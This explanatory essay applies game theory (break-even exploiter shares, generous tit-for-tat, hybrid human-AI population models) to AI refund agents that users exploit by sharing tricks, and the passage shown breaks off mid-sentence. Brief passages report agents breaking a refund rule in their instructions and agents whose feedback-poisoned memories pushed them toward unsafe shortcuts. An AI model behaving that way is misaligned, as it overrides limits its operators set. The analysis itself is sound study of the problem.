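# How Generous AI Agents Fare as Users Share Ways to Exploit Them

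## Why the payoff to generosity depends on how many users exploit it

An AI service agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that deals with customers for a business. Besides answering questions, many of these agents can issue refunds, apply discounts or waive fees, and someone has to decide how much proof they should require first.

An agent might refund any claim of up to 20 yuan, a little under three US dollars, without proof. If a customer writes that the fruit arrived spoiled, the agent returns the money and doesn't ask for the fruit back. Some Chinese shopping platforms already work roughly this way, using a mix of chatbots, automatic review and staff. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who handle refunds for merchants or platforms there. One platform worker said that refund-only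 claims of up to 20 yuan mostly go straight through and count as an "internal loss". Another thought that such claims should generally go to a human, so practice seems to vary. There are economic reasons for the leniency. A fruit seller put the profit on one order at about one yuan, far too little to pay for the labor of reporting a customer to the regulator. A clothing seller said that one bad review costs more than the sale of several garments brings in.

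The agent in this example follows a generous strategy, meaning it at least sometimes keeps cooperating with someone who has not cooperated or whose claim is unproven. The operator is the business or person who deploys the agent and bears the cost of its concessions. An exploiter is a user who takes a concession the operator did not intend for them, such as the buyer who reports spoiled fruit while eating it. A trick is a repeatable, shareable way of getting such a concession. Tricks need no technical skill. Users got discounts from the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's Project Vend, and a one-dollar price for a Chevrolet from a car dealer's chatbot, through plain conversation.

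Honest users and exploiters can send the same message. In a test case from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a customer reports that a $158.25 order arrived damaged, which fits an honest buyer and an opportunist equally well. The agent has to look up the account history to learn that the customer has placed 60 orders over almost four years and received only one earlier refund. An operator whose customers are new, or who finds the lookup too expensive, has to choose one policy for everyone.

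### The break-even share

Compare generous treatment with strict treatment, meaning that the agent pays only on proof. Let g be what the operator gains, on average, by treating an honest user generously instead of strictly. Let L be what the operator loses by treating an exploiter generously instead of strictly. The exploiter share, p, is the fraction of the agent's interactions that are with exploiters. Per interaction, generosity then beats strictness by

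(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is positive as long as g is larger than p × (g + L), which is to say as long as

p < g / (g + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, p*, at which generous treatment earns the operator exactly as much as strict treatment.

If g is $2 and L is $38, the break-even share p* is 2/40, or 5%. Each exploiter wipes out the gain from 19 honest users, so the operator breaks even with one exploiter in every 20 interactions. If L doubles to $76, p* falls to 2/78, or about 2.6%. This is close to half because p* is nearly g divided by L when L is much larger than g. Doubling both g and L leaves p* unchanged, since it depends only on their ratio. The table shows the operator's gain or loss from generosity, in dollars, over 1,000 interactions with g at $2.

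| Exploiter share | L = $38 | L = $76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1,600 | +1,220 |
| 2.5% | +1,000 | +50 |
| 5% | 0 | −1,900 |
| 10% | −2,000 | −5,800 |

Game theorists and biologists call a strategy's payoff frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the other strategies are. Here the relationship is linear. With L at $38, each additional percentage point of exploiters lowers the agent's average payoff per interaction by 40 cents. The agent can make a profit one day and lose heavily the next without behaving any differently, just because the mix of users has changed.

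Because p is the share of interactions, not people, one frequent exploiter can raise it as much as many occasional ones. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the same piece of false evidence had appeared in claims against four shops at once. The share can also differ a great deal between groups of customers, so the operator can decide how generous to be with each group by comparing that group's p with its own p*. Hadero (2024), in *Inside ‘returnless refunds,’ where you can get your money back*, reports that many US retailers use algorithms to decide who may keep an unwanted item and still get a refund, based partly on the customer's record of buying and returning.

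### Where g and L come from

Part of g is the money saved by not requiring a return. In Hadero's example, recovering a $20 T-shirt might cost $30 in shipping and handling. A retailer who lets an honest customer keep the shirt saves $30 and gives up goods worth at most $20, so g is at least $10 before counting any goodwill. If an exploiter would not have made a claim had a return been required, L is the $20 refund. With g at $10, the break-even share is 10/(10 + 20), so the retailer does better by insisting on returns only if more than a third of the people making such claims are exploiters.

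The rest of g is harder to measure. It includes the value of keeping honest customers, avoiding disputes, and forgiving errors, whether the customer's or the seller's own. One of Hadero's shoppers, who runs a lice-removal service in New York, got a refund from Amazon for a roughly $300 desk that arrived with parts missing, and Amazon did not want the desk back. She routinely buys towels and other supplies there, so her business was worth keeping. But a false claim for the same desk would cost about $300, and if g were still only $10, the break-even share would drop to about 3%. Operators therefore have good reason to cap generosity by the size of the claim, as the 20-yuan rule does.

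L can also be smaller than it looks, because strictness has costs too. If checking a claim costs more than paying it, as many of the merchants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described, then L is negative and generosity is cheaper even with a known exploiter. This holds for a single claim considered alone, but not if paying it teaches the customer or their friends to make more claims.

Sometimes g is close to zero. KrASIA's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds* described the benefit of these refunds to the platforms as "marginal at best". When g is zero, generosity's advantage is −p × L, so the operator breaks even if there are no exploiters and loses if there are any. In theory, refunds without returns need not be like this. *Should A Platform Adopt the Refund-Only Policy?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a case in which they correct a distortion in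 prices and leave nobody worse off.

The definition of an operator assumes that whoever grants the concession also bears the loss. On the Chinese platforms, the platform approved refunds, while merchants complained that they lost goods and revenue to claims nobody had properly investigated, according to TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025). Platform and merchant then have a different g and a different L, so no single break-even share applies to both. Guo finds the same split in *Lenient or Stringent*, using a model where some customers are ethical, others claim refunds regardless of what they received, and nobody can tell them apart with certainty. In that model, either the platform or the retailer may want the stricter policy.

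In Guo's model, having fewer opportunistic customers can leave both the retailer and the platform worse off, because the strictness of the policy changes in response. The break-even share p* doesn't capture this effect, since it compares two fixed treatments with everything else held constant. Real sellers can also choose policies between those two. *Partial Refunds or Money-Back Guarantees?* argues that when opportunistic returns are significant, a seller earns more by keeping part of the price. A partial refund lowers L but also reduces g, because honest customers pay the deduction too.

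### Copying and repair

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it can change because users talk to each other. Social learning means changing one's behavior after seeing or hearing what others did, and it is common in refund abuse. Research supported by the University of Portsmouth (2026) analyzed nearly 500,000 posts on Telegram and cybercrime forums, where fraudsters openly share their techniques.

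Many models in this field assume a narrower kind of social learning, payoff-based copying, in which people adopt the behavior of those who earned more. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses a common version. Each individual picks a role model at random, compares payoffs, and switches to the role model's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference. The probability is one half when payoffs are equal, and a parameter called the intensity of selection sets how steeply it rises. Copying a trick that was posted with proof of what it earned fits this model fairly well, though people also try tricks they have only heard about, without knowing what anyone earned.

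If g and L are both positive, generosity earns less than strictness above some exploiter share, p*. How large g and L are, and whether real exploiter shares come near p*, are open questions. A separate claim is that shared tricks push the exploiter share past p* before the operator can respond, which requires people to copy quickly and the operator to react slowly. Neither claim implies the other. A seller with thin margins may be past p* on the first day without any copying, and a trick that reaches a million readers may stop working by that evening.

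The Chinese refund policy shows how hard it is to get from the arithmetic to the claim that exploits spread quickly. Pinduoduo introduced refunds without returns for perishable goods in 2021, and TechNode reports that they were an industry norm across product categories by 2023. In April 2025 five platforms announced revisions after what Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) called widespread abuse. The revisions may mean that generosity failed as exploiters multiplied, but merchants were also complaining loudly and the authorities were applying pressure. Neither report gives the exploiter share at the start or the end. The policy also lasted four years, which is a long time if users copy exploits as fast as the pessimistic account requires.

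How fast an operator can respond depends on what has to change. A model update changes the numbers set by training. The model's developer normally has to make it, and is often a different company from the operator. The operator can directly change the model's written instructions, its tools (such as a function that issues refunds), and its spending limits. Amazon narrowed its refunds without returns by rewriting the conditions for them, which didn't require retraining a model. These refunds now cover late or missing deliveries, damaged goods that are non-returnable, and items unsafe to send back.

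Some of these repairs are more dependable than others. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), agents running on leading models broke a refund rule in their instructions, while a software check outside the model enforced it.

An agent with a memory can also become less safe without any change to its model. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents stored their past answers with simulated feedback that rewarded risky shortcuts and penalized burdensome precautions. Over three rounds of tool-using tasks, one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, went from 73.5% unsafe responses to 94%. The agents' memories contained misleading entries from the start, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary service. Still, a repair may have to correct an agent's memory as well as its instructions.

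The repair interval is the time from a trick's first use to the change that stops it. Any kind of change counts, so the release dates of new models don't reliably measure the interval. An operator who lowers a refund limit the same afternoon a trick appears, and so stops it, has a short repair interval even if the next model update is months away.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

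The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard game theory model of whether to cooperate with someone who may not cooperate back. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) gives the usual notation for the payoffs. Both players get R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R they would have received if both had cooperated.

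The donation game is a simpler special case. Each player either cooperates, paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, or defects, which means doing nothing, where b > c > 0. The table shows what the row player earns.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

When players meet at random in a large population where a fraction x cooperate, and each pair plays only once, a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb. Both payoffs are frequency-dependent, since they rise with x, but the gap between them is always c. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the gap for a finite population of N players as c + b/(N − 1). The gap is larger there because cooperators cannot meet themselves, so they meet cooperators slightly less often than defectors do. In both cases defectors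 earn more at every mix of players, so there is no break-even share. In the terms of the refund agent, g is −c, because in a single meeting kindness to a cooperator costs c and the cooperator would have given just as much without it.

A second meeting can make g positive. Suppose that an honest partner repays a favor once, an exploiter never does, and neither gives anything to a player who did not give first. The generous player then gives up c every time and receives b from the honest fraction of partners, 1 − p. This makes g equal to b − c against an honest partner and L equal to c against an exploiter, so the break-even share of exploiters is 1 − c/b. With b at 3 and c at 1, generosity yields a net gain until two thirds of partners are exploiters. With b at 40 and c at 38, the limit falls to 5%, as in the refund example.

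## Repeated-game models of generous strategies among defectors

In the two-meeting example, a favor benefited the giver because honest partners returned it. In longer relationships, each player can respond to what the other has done. Game theorists study these relationships by repeating the donation game. After every round, the same two players meet again with continuation probability d, so a relationship lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, or ten rounds when d = 0.9.

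### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* recounts the two computer tournaments that made the strategy famous. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Axelrod gathered 14 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, added one of his own, and played them all against each other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won.

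After the first tournament, Axelrod found that a more lenient program, tit for two tats, would have won if anyone had entered it. It retaliates only after two defections in a row. Someone entered it in the second tournament, in 1979, but it finished 24th out of 63 because other entrants had written programs to exploit lenient players by defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punishes. With the payoffs Discover uses (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a program that alternates this way averages 4 points a round against tit for two tats, which averages 1.5.

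A different problem with tit-for-tat is that it can't recover from mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben both play it and Ann defects by accident in round 5. In round 6 Ben copies her defection, while Ann cooperates because Ben had cooperated. In round 7 they swap roles, and they go on alternating defections until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes. Each then earns (b − c)/2 per round in the donation game, which is half of what steady cooperation would bring and the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. With Discover's payoffs, the loss is only 25%.

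Generous tit-for-tat can end a cycle of retaliation. The player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability q by cooperating anyway. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary tit-for-tat, and setting it to 1 gives unconditional cooperation. After one accidental defection between two generous players, the expected number of retaliations is (1 − q)/q, which is nine if they forgive one defection in ten and two if they forgive one in three.

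### The limit on forgiveness

More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but it also makes defection cheaper for the partner. In a very long game against generous tit-for-tat, someone who always defects receives b in a fraction q of the rounds, or bq per round. Steady cooperation would bring that person b − c. Defection therefore pays once q exceeds (b − c)/b, which is

q = 1 − c/b

This is the donation-game version of a limit that the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund used in 1992. Usage of the name varies. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, define generous tit-for-tat as forgiving at exactly this rate. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, apply it to any q, as we do here. (The same expression, 1 − c/b, gave the break-even share in the two-meeting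 example, but there it was a fraction of partners and here it is a probability of forgiving.)

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on q, the probability of forgiving a defection, is two thirds. Popular accounts, including Discover's, usually give the best rate as one in three because they use different payoffs. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a constant defector gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, which averages more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation only if q is above one half. But defecting once and then returning to cooperation can beat steady cooperation at a lower q. The defector gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The expected loss, 3(1 − q), is less than 2 whenever q is above one third. In the donation game, both kinds of defection start to beat cooperation at the same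 value of q.

Nowak and Sigmund tested whether an evolving population would arrive at generous tit-for-tat. They simulated about 100 strategies with random degrees of tolerance and let the high scorers multiply. At first, generous strategies kept winning. Nowak and Sigmund then discovered that Nowak's homemade random number generator had been producing some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. Once they fixed it, constant defection took over every time.

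Making about 1% of the starting population tit-for-tat players reversed the result. Defectors still dominated for about 100 generations and nearly wiped out the players they exploited. They then had mostly each other to play against, while the surviving tit-for-tat players did well among themselves and multiplied. Generous tit-for-tat could not have started this recovery alone, but by about generation 300 it had replaced tit-for-tat because it lost less to mistakes. Sigmund compared tit-for-tat to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

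### How many generous players it takes

We can calculate how common generous players must be to do better than unconditional defectors. Assume that nobody makes mistakes. Against a defector, a generous player cooperates in round one and then with probability q in each later round. Over the whole relationship, the expected fraction of rounds in which the defector gets help is

k = 1 − d + qd

With d = 0.9 and q = 1/3, k is 0.4, or four rounds in an average relationship of ten. The table gives the row player's payoff per round.

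| | Meets a generous player | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | b − c | −ck |
| Defector | bk | 0 |

Let x be the share of generous players in a large population whose members meet at random. Generous players average x(b − c) − (1 − x)ck, and defectors average xbk. Collecting the terms in x, generous players earn more when

x(b − c)(1 − k) > ck

Because 1 − k equals d(1 − q), this becomes

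x > c(1 − d + qd) / [(b − c)d(1 − q)]

Here are the results for b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9.

| Probability of forgiving, q | Smallest share of generous players | Largest share of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 6% | 94% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 11% |

The more forgiving the strategy, the fewer exploiters it can tolerate, and this tolerance falls faster as q rises. Going from q = 0.5 to q = 0.6 lowers it almost as much as going from 0 to 1/3. At about q = 0.63, the required share of generous players reaches 100%, and even a lone defector does better than the generous players around it. In general, this happens at q = 1 − c/(bd), which approaches 1 − c/b as relationships get longer.

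Tkadlec and colleagues find the same threshold for infinitely long games. They describe the contest as bistable, meaning that either strategy can resist the other once it is common enough. They also work out which strategy prevails if chance occasionally carries a small minority past that point. In a large population with only these two strategies, where the missing one is rarely reintroduced, generous tit-for-tat prevails if q is below (b − c)/(b + c), and defection prevails if q is above it. With b = 3 and c = 1, that value is one half. A population that forgives 60% of defections can therefore resist a few defectors in an infinitely long game and still spend most of its time defecting.

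### Which generous strategies resist replacement

The calculation so far allows only two kinds of player. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) test generous strategies against every possible rival, including ones with long memories. They focus on zero-determinant strategies, which let a player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the partner does.

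In the generous version, the generous player loses more than the partner whenever play departs from mutual cooperation. χ is the partner's loss divided by the generous player's loss. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, where both lose equally, and 0 for generous tit-for-tat at the forgiveness limit, where the partner loses nothing by defecting.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if a single newcomer playing something else has at most a 1/N chance of eventually converting the whole population of N players. A newcomer would have exactly that chance if payoffs made no difference. They prove that generous zero-determinant strategies are robust when χ is below 1 and at least

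(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

Generous tit-for-tat belongs to this family in the donation game, so we can express the condition as a probability of forgiving. For very long games with b = 3 and c = 1, the result is as follows.

| Population size | Smallest robust χ | Largest robust q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 29% |

Forgiving one defection in three is slightly too generous by this standard, and forgiving two in three is far too generous. The standard is so strict because the most dangerous newcomers cooperate with each other while exploiting everyone else. Against newcomers who always defect, the same method gives an upper limit of 57% forgiveness in a large population.

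Stewart and Plotkin's other main result qualifies the claim that generosity needs exploiters to be rare. In any population of more than two, natural selection favors some generous strategies as replacements for any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't settle on full mutual cooperation, including constant defection. A generous strategy can therefore spread from a single player when everyone else is a defector, even though one player is far below the share that the threshold requires.

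"Favors" here means only that a lone player's strategy has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N. In a calculation by Baek and colleagues for a population of 100, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over with a probability of 1.3%, compared with 1% if payoffs didn't matter. Generous players in these models still earn less on average when their share of the population is below the threshold, but when payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy, a minority can pass it by chance.

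Stewart and Plotkin's formula assumes this weak influence, which biologists call weak selection. The work of Tkadlec and colleagues implies that, for any fixed strength of selection, a lone generous player's chance of converting a population of defectors shrinks exponentially as the population grows, because luck helps less in larger populations. An earlier paper, *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, likewise found that selection favors tit-for-tat taking over from defectors only at intermediate population sizes. Selection doesn't favor this in very small groups because helping a partner also means helping one of your few competitors.

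Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations with stronger selection, in which newcomers could use any strategy that depends on the previous round. Populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Those strategies are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so this doesn't mean that populations were generous most of the time. In the smallest populations, extortionate strategies were common and generous ones were nearly absent.

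### Cycles of cooperation and defection

A generous population can become vulnerable to defectors before any arrive. If everyone cooperates and nobody makes mistakes, a generous tit-for-tat player behaves like an unconditional cooperator and earns the same, so the mix of the two strategies drifts by chance. If it drifts far enough toward unconditional cooperation, a defector who arrives can exploit nearly everyone without retaliation, and others copy the defector. Nowak and Sigmund described this danger in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). They proposed a different strategy, which repeats a move that paid off and otherwise switches. Its players exploit unconditional cooperators, which keeps those cooperators from accumulating.

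Defection need not be permanent either. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a finite population that can use constant defection, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. The population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. It can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though constant defection is the only one of the three strategies that a player always loses by abandoning while everyone else keeps using it.

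Other assumptions lead to less cooperation on average. In the version by Baek and colleagues, with 100 players and a 1% error rate, the population spends 61.9% of its time in constant defection. They attribute this to the number of newcomers needed for each step of the cycle. Among defectors, tit-for-tat gains an advantage only once two players use it. A single unconditional cooperator has an advantage among error-prone tit-for-tat players, and so does a single defector among unconditional cooperators.

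Tkadlec and colleagues add generous tit-for-tat to the cycle and prove that, if new strategies appear very rarely, a large population ends up defecting almost all the time. They find much more cooperation when players often try strategies at random. In one set of simulations with 100 players, cooperation had a cost of 0.7 for every unit of benefit, and generous players forgave a tenth of defections. About 90% of moves were cooperative when players picked a random strategy in roughly 2.5% to 6% of their updates, but nearly everyone defected nearly all the time when they did so in less than 0.4%.

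Random switching keeps introducing generous players into defecting populations, where they may reach the critical number. It also keeps a few defectors in generous populations, which makes unconditional cooperators score lower than players using generous tit-for-tat. A low level of exploitation can thus keep a generous population from becoming too generous. Similarly, after a year with almost no false claims, the operator of a refund agent might see its checks as wasted money, but removing them would make the agent easier to exploit.

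### Applying the models to a deployed agent

These models apply only when partners meet repeatedly and recognize each other. An exploiter who opens a new account for every claim is always in round one, where generous and ordinary tit-for-tat both cooperate. The agent helps that person every time, as it would with q = 1, however strict its rule for repeat offenders.

Short relationships hurt generous players even when nobody hides. If b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3 stay fixed but d falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so that an average relationship lasts 2.5 rounds, the largest share of defectors that generous players can tolerate drops from 67% to 25%. At d = 0.5, or two rounds on average, generous players can't beat defectors at any share.

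Retaliation also requires knowing that the partner defected. In the basic models each player sees the other's last move, but a refund agent usually can't see whether the fruit was spoiled. It could look for patterns over time, and *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) models roughly this. The player in the model keeps updating its estimate of a partner's strategy from the partner's moves, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Being more generous than the estimated strategy works better when the benefit of cooperation is high relative to its cost. But the estimates take many rounds to become precise. The simulated relationships ran for 700 rounds, and few customers contact a shop that often.

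The models also assume a single population in which everyone plays everyone and anyone can copy anyone. Users of a deployed agent copy each other, but they don't become agents, and the agent doesn't become a user. This difference matters a great deal for the threshold calculation. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, the defectors declined because they ran out of victims and had to play each other. Exploiters of a service agent never have to play each other, because each one plays the same agent no matter how many of them there are.

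If b is what the agent's help is worth to a user and c is what the user gives up by dealing honestly, a user who is always honest earns b − c per round, and one who always exploits the agent earns bk. Honesty is better if q is below 1 − c/(bd), or 63% in our example, regardless of how many other users exploit the agent. The forgiveness limit therefore still applies to a deployed agent, at least for users it recognizes and whose cheating it detects, but the threshold share doesn't. If the agent forgives less than the limit, each user earns more by being honest, even when everyone else is cheating. If it forgives more, users who copy higher earners will keep switching to exploitation, whatever the share of exploiters. Models with fixed AI agents in human populations represent this kind of one-sided copying directly.

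The operator's profits still depend on the exploiter share, because generous and strict treatment earn the same only at the break-even share. But an agent can be worth running even if it earns less than its exploiters. In the error-free model with d = 0.9 and c = 1, an agent that forgives a third of defections loses 4 over an average relationship with a constant defector, while a tit-for-tat agent loses 1. Both agents earn the same with honest users. Forgiveness can therefore earn more than tit-for-tat only by repairing mistakes, such as when the agent wrongly treats an honest claim as false. If there are no mistakes to repair, the break-even share for forgiving is zero.

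Letting the agent learn separately from the user can help or hurt the agent. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) argue that evolution within one population can't, in principle, produce a lasting gap between players' payoffs, because everyone selects from the same pool of strategies. They instead model two separate learners, one that can respond to both players' previous moves and one that can respond only to its partner's. The better-informed player usually ends up exploited, because it learns to respond more generously to defection. A fuller record of the conversation therefore might not protect an agent that adapts to each user.

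*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) gives a more hopeful example. With b = 2 and c = 1, two learners that each tried to raise only their own payoff reached mutual cooperation in 6% of simulations. The researchers then replaced one of them with a learner that tried to raise the pair's total payoff and keep the two payoffs close together. Most pairs ended up cooperating, although the other learner was still selfish. The replacement cooperated conditionally, which eventually made cooperation the selfish learner's best response.

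An operator could aim for the same effect with regular customers by making honesty the most profitable way to deal with the agent. But this depends on the partner's own experience over many rounds, so it won't influence someone who reads about a trick online, uses it once and leaves.

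## Population models in which people copy each other and AI agents stay fixed

An agent can't retaliate against someone who tries a trick once and leaves, but that person can still tell others how it went. To study this, modelers leave out repeated meetings and let people learn from each other instead. They add AI agents whose behavior never changes and work out what the humans end up doing.

### Samaritan and Discriminatory agents

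*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of this setup, with N humans and M AI agents. At any given time, each human is either a cooperator or a defector, and earns the average payoff from one-shot games against all the other players. Players have no memory or reputation.

From time to time a human updates by the payoff-based copying described in the first section, with the agents among the possible role models. The probability of copying is

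1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is the role model's payoff minus the human's own. Modelers call this the Fermi rule because Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco took the formula from the physics of particles in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The parameter β, the intensity of selection, corresponds to an inverse temperature. At β = 0 people copy at random, and at very high β they copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

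| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 more | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The size of β means nothing without the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

Zimmaro and colleagues compare two main kinds of agent. A Samaritan agent cooperates with everyone, including defectors. A Discriminatory agent cooperates only with cooperators, and the basic model assumes it can always identify them. A Samaritan refund agent would pay every claim, while a Discriminatory one would pay only the honest ones.

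Samaritan agents bring about more human cooperation than Discriminatory agents when β is small, but less when β is large.

### Why the ranking depends on β

Take the donation game again, and suppose that k of the humans cooperate. With Samaritan agents, the average payoffs are

cooperator: b(k − 1 + M)/(N + M − 1) − c

defector: b(k + M)/(N + M − 1)

Defectors therefore earn c + b/(N + M − 1) more than cooperators, which is the gap from the first section with the agents included. Adding Samaritan agents hardly changes this advantage. With N = 100, b = 3 and c = 1, it is 1.03 without agents and 1.02 with 60. It would be the same if the agents always defected, because agents that treat everyone alike give nobody a reason to cooperate.

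Samaritan agents help only because humans may copy them. A defector looking for a role model can find k human cooperators and M agents who all cooperate. A cooperator who might switch the other way can learn defection only from human defectors. If G is the defectors' payoff advantage, the expected number of switches to cooperation for each switch to defection is

(k + M)/k × e^(−βG)

Without agents the first factor is 1, so defection spreads. With agents it is above 1, and very large when few humans cooperate. The two flows balance at

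k = M / (e^(βG) − 1)

If this comes out above N, everyone ends up cooperating.

Discriminatory agents work the other way round. A human who looks at one sees their own behavior returned, so there is nothing new to copy. But a cooperator gains b − c from each agent and a defector gains nothing. Against this, cooperators fall behind by b + (N − 1)c in total in their games with other humans. Cooperation pays when

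M(b − c) > b + (N − 1)c

which is the same as (M − 1)(b − c) > cN. With N = 100, b = 3 and c = 1, this becomes 2(M − 1) > 100. At 51 agents the two behaviors earn the same, and from 52 agents on, cooperators earn more. That is about a third of all 152 players. In a very large population the agents' share has to exceed c/b, which is again one third.

The next table applies these formulas to 100 humans, with b = 3 and c = 1, and shows the number of human cooperators that copying pushes the population toward.

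| β | 20 Samaritan | 20 Discriminatory | 60 Samaritan | 60 Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If payoffs barely affect whom people copy, the example of 20 Samaritan agents is enough to convert everybody to cooperation, while 20 Discriminatory agents can't make cooperation earn more than defection. If payoffs matter a lot, nobody copies a Samaritan, because Samaritans earn less than defectors.

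In a group of this size, luck may well decide the outcome shown as 100 in the top right corner. With 60 Discriminatory agents, cooperators are ahead by only 0.11 on average, so at β = 0.1 just 50.3% of switches go toward cooperation.

The pattern also appears when each person meets only some of the others. Simulations on a square grid, and on a network where a few people have very many contacts, gave high cooperation with Samaritan agents at low β. At high β, Samaritan agents in the second kind of network did little more than prevent complete defection. The simulations placed the agents at random, so they didn't test what happens when the agents hold the best-connected positions.

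### Whether users copy a refund agent

The low-β result would apply to a refund agent only if users took the agent as a role model, and it is hard to see what they would copy. The agent grants refunds, which customers can't do, and customers have no reason to compare their earnings with a program's.

If humans copy only each other, the factor (k + M)/k returns to 1, and switches to defection outnumber switches to cooperation at every β. Both Samaritan columns in the table drop to zero. The Discriminatory columns don't change, because those agents never relied on humans copying them. The half of the main result that favors unconditional generosity therefore doesn't carry over to customer service.

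Zimmaro and colleagues also find that when humans in their model can tell agents from people, cooperation rises if humans imitate the agents regardless of how little the agents earn. With 20 Samaritan agents and β = 10 among the humans, copying an agent half the time regardless of payoff would keep about ten humans in a hundred cooperating, instead of none.

The model leaves out other ways people might respond to kindness, such as feeling that they ought to return it. But the experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, with 1,152 participants, gives little reason to expect this. People cooperated as much with fair AI agents as with other people, but not as much with agents that had a purely cooperative persona.

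The number of agents also doesn't matter here. The threshold of 52 exists because humans in the model interact mostly with each other, and defecting gives them a higher payoff in those interactions. Customers making refund claims deal only with the agent, so even with only one Discriminatory agent, honesty is the better strategy whenever b is above c.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of these models, gives another reason why counting agents is misleading. Modelers usually treat the agents as independent, but one company may own all of them. Fifty-two copies of one refund agent share the same policy, so a trick that works on one probably works on the other 51.

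### Imperfect recognition

Perfect recognition is a lot to ask of an agent that can't see whether the fruit was spoiled. We can relax it. Let a be the agent's probability of helping a cooperator minus its probability of helping a defector. This is 1 for a perfect Discriminatory agent and 0 for a Samaritan. Counting payoffs alone, cooperation now pays when

M(ab − c) > b + (N − 1)c

Here are the numbers of agents needed for 100 humans if the agents misjudge cooperators and defectors equally often, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

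| Share of people misjudged | a | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 73 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 128 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 511 |
| One third | 0.33 | No number is enough |

At these payoffs, an agent that judges two out of three people correctly does better than guessing but gives people no net reward for cooperating.

For a refund agent that deals with users directly, the condition is just ab > c. If the agent pays every honest claim and mistakenly pays a fraction q of false ones, then a = 1 − q, and users do better by being honest as long as q < 1 − c/b. This is the same as the forgiveness limit in the repeated game, but here it applies without repeated interactions because the agent can judge the current claim without remembering the customer.

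A good trick makes a false claim look honest, which raises q toward 1 for whoever uses it. The Discriminatory agent then acts like a Samaritan toward those users, though it hasn't changed and may treat everyone else as accurately as before. The operator would get no warning of this from an average error rate measured before the trick appeared.

### Separate roles in the Ultimatum Game

Zimmaro and colleagues put humans and agents in one population, where everyone has the same role. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles, which is closer to the relation between a shop and its customers. It uses the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a receiver either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

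The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%. Receivers either insist on 50% or accept anything from 10% up. Humans follow the Fermi rule, but copy only players in their own role. Song and colleagues then add one or more of these agents:

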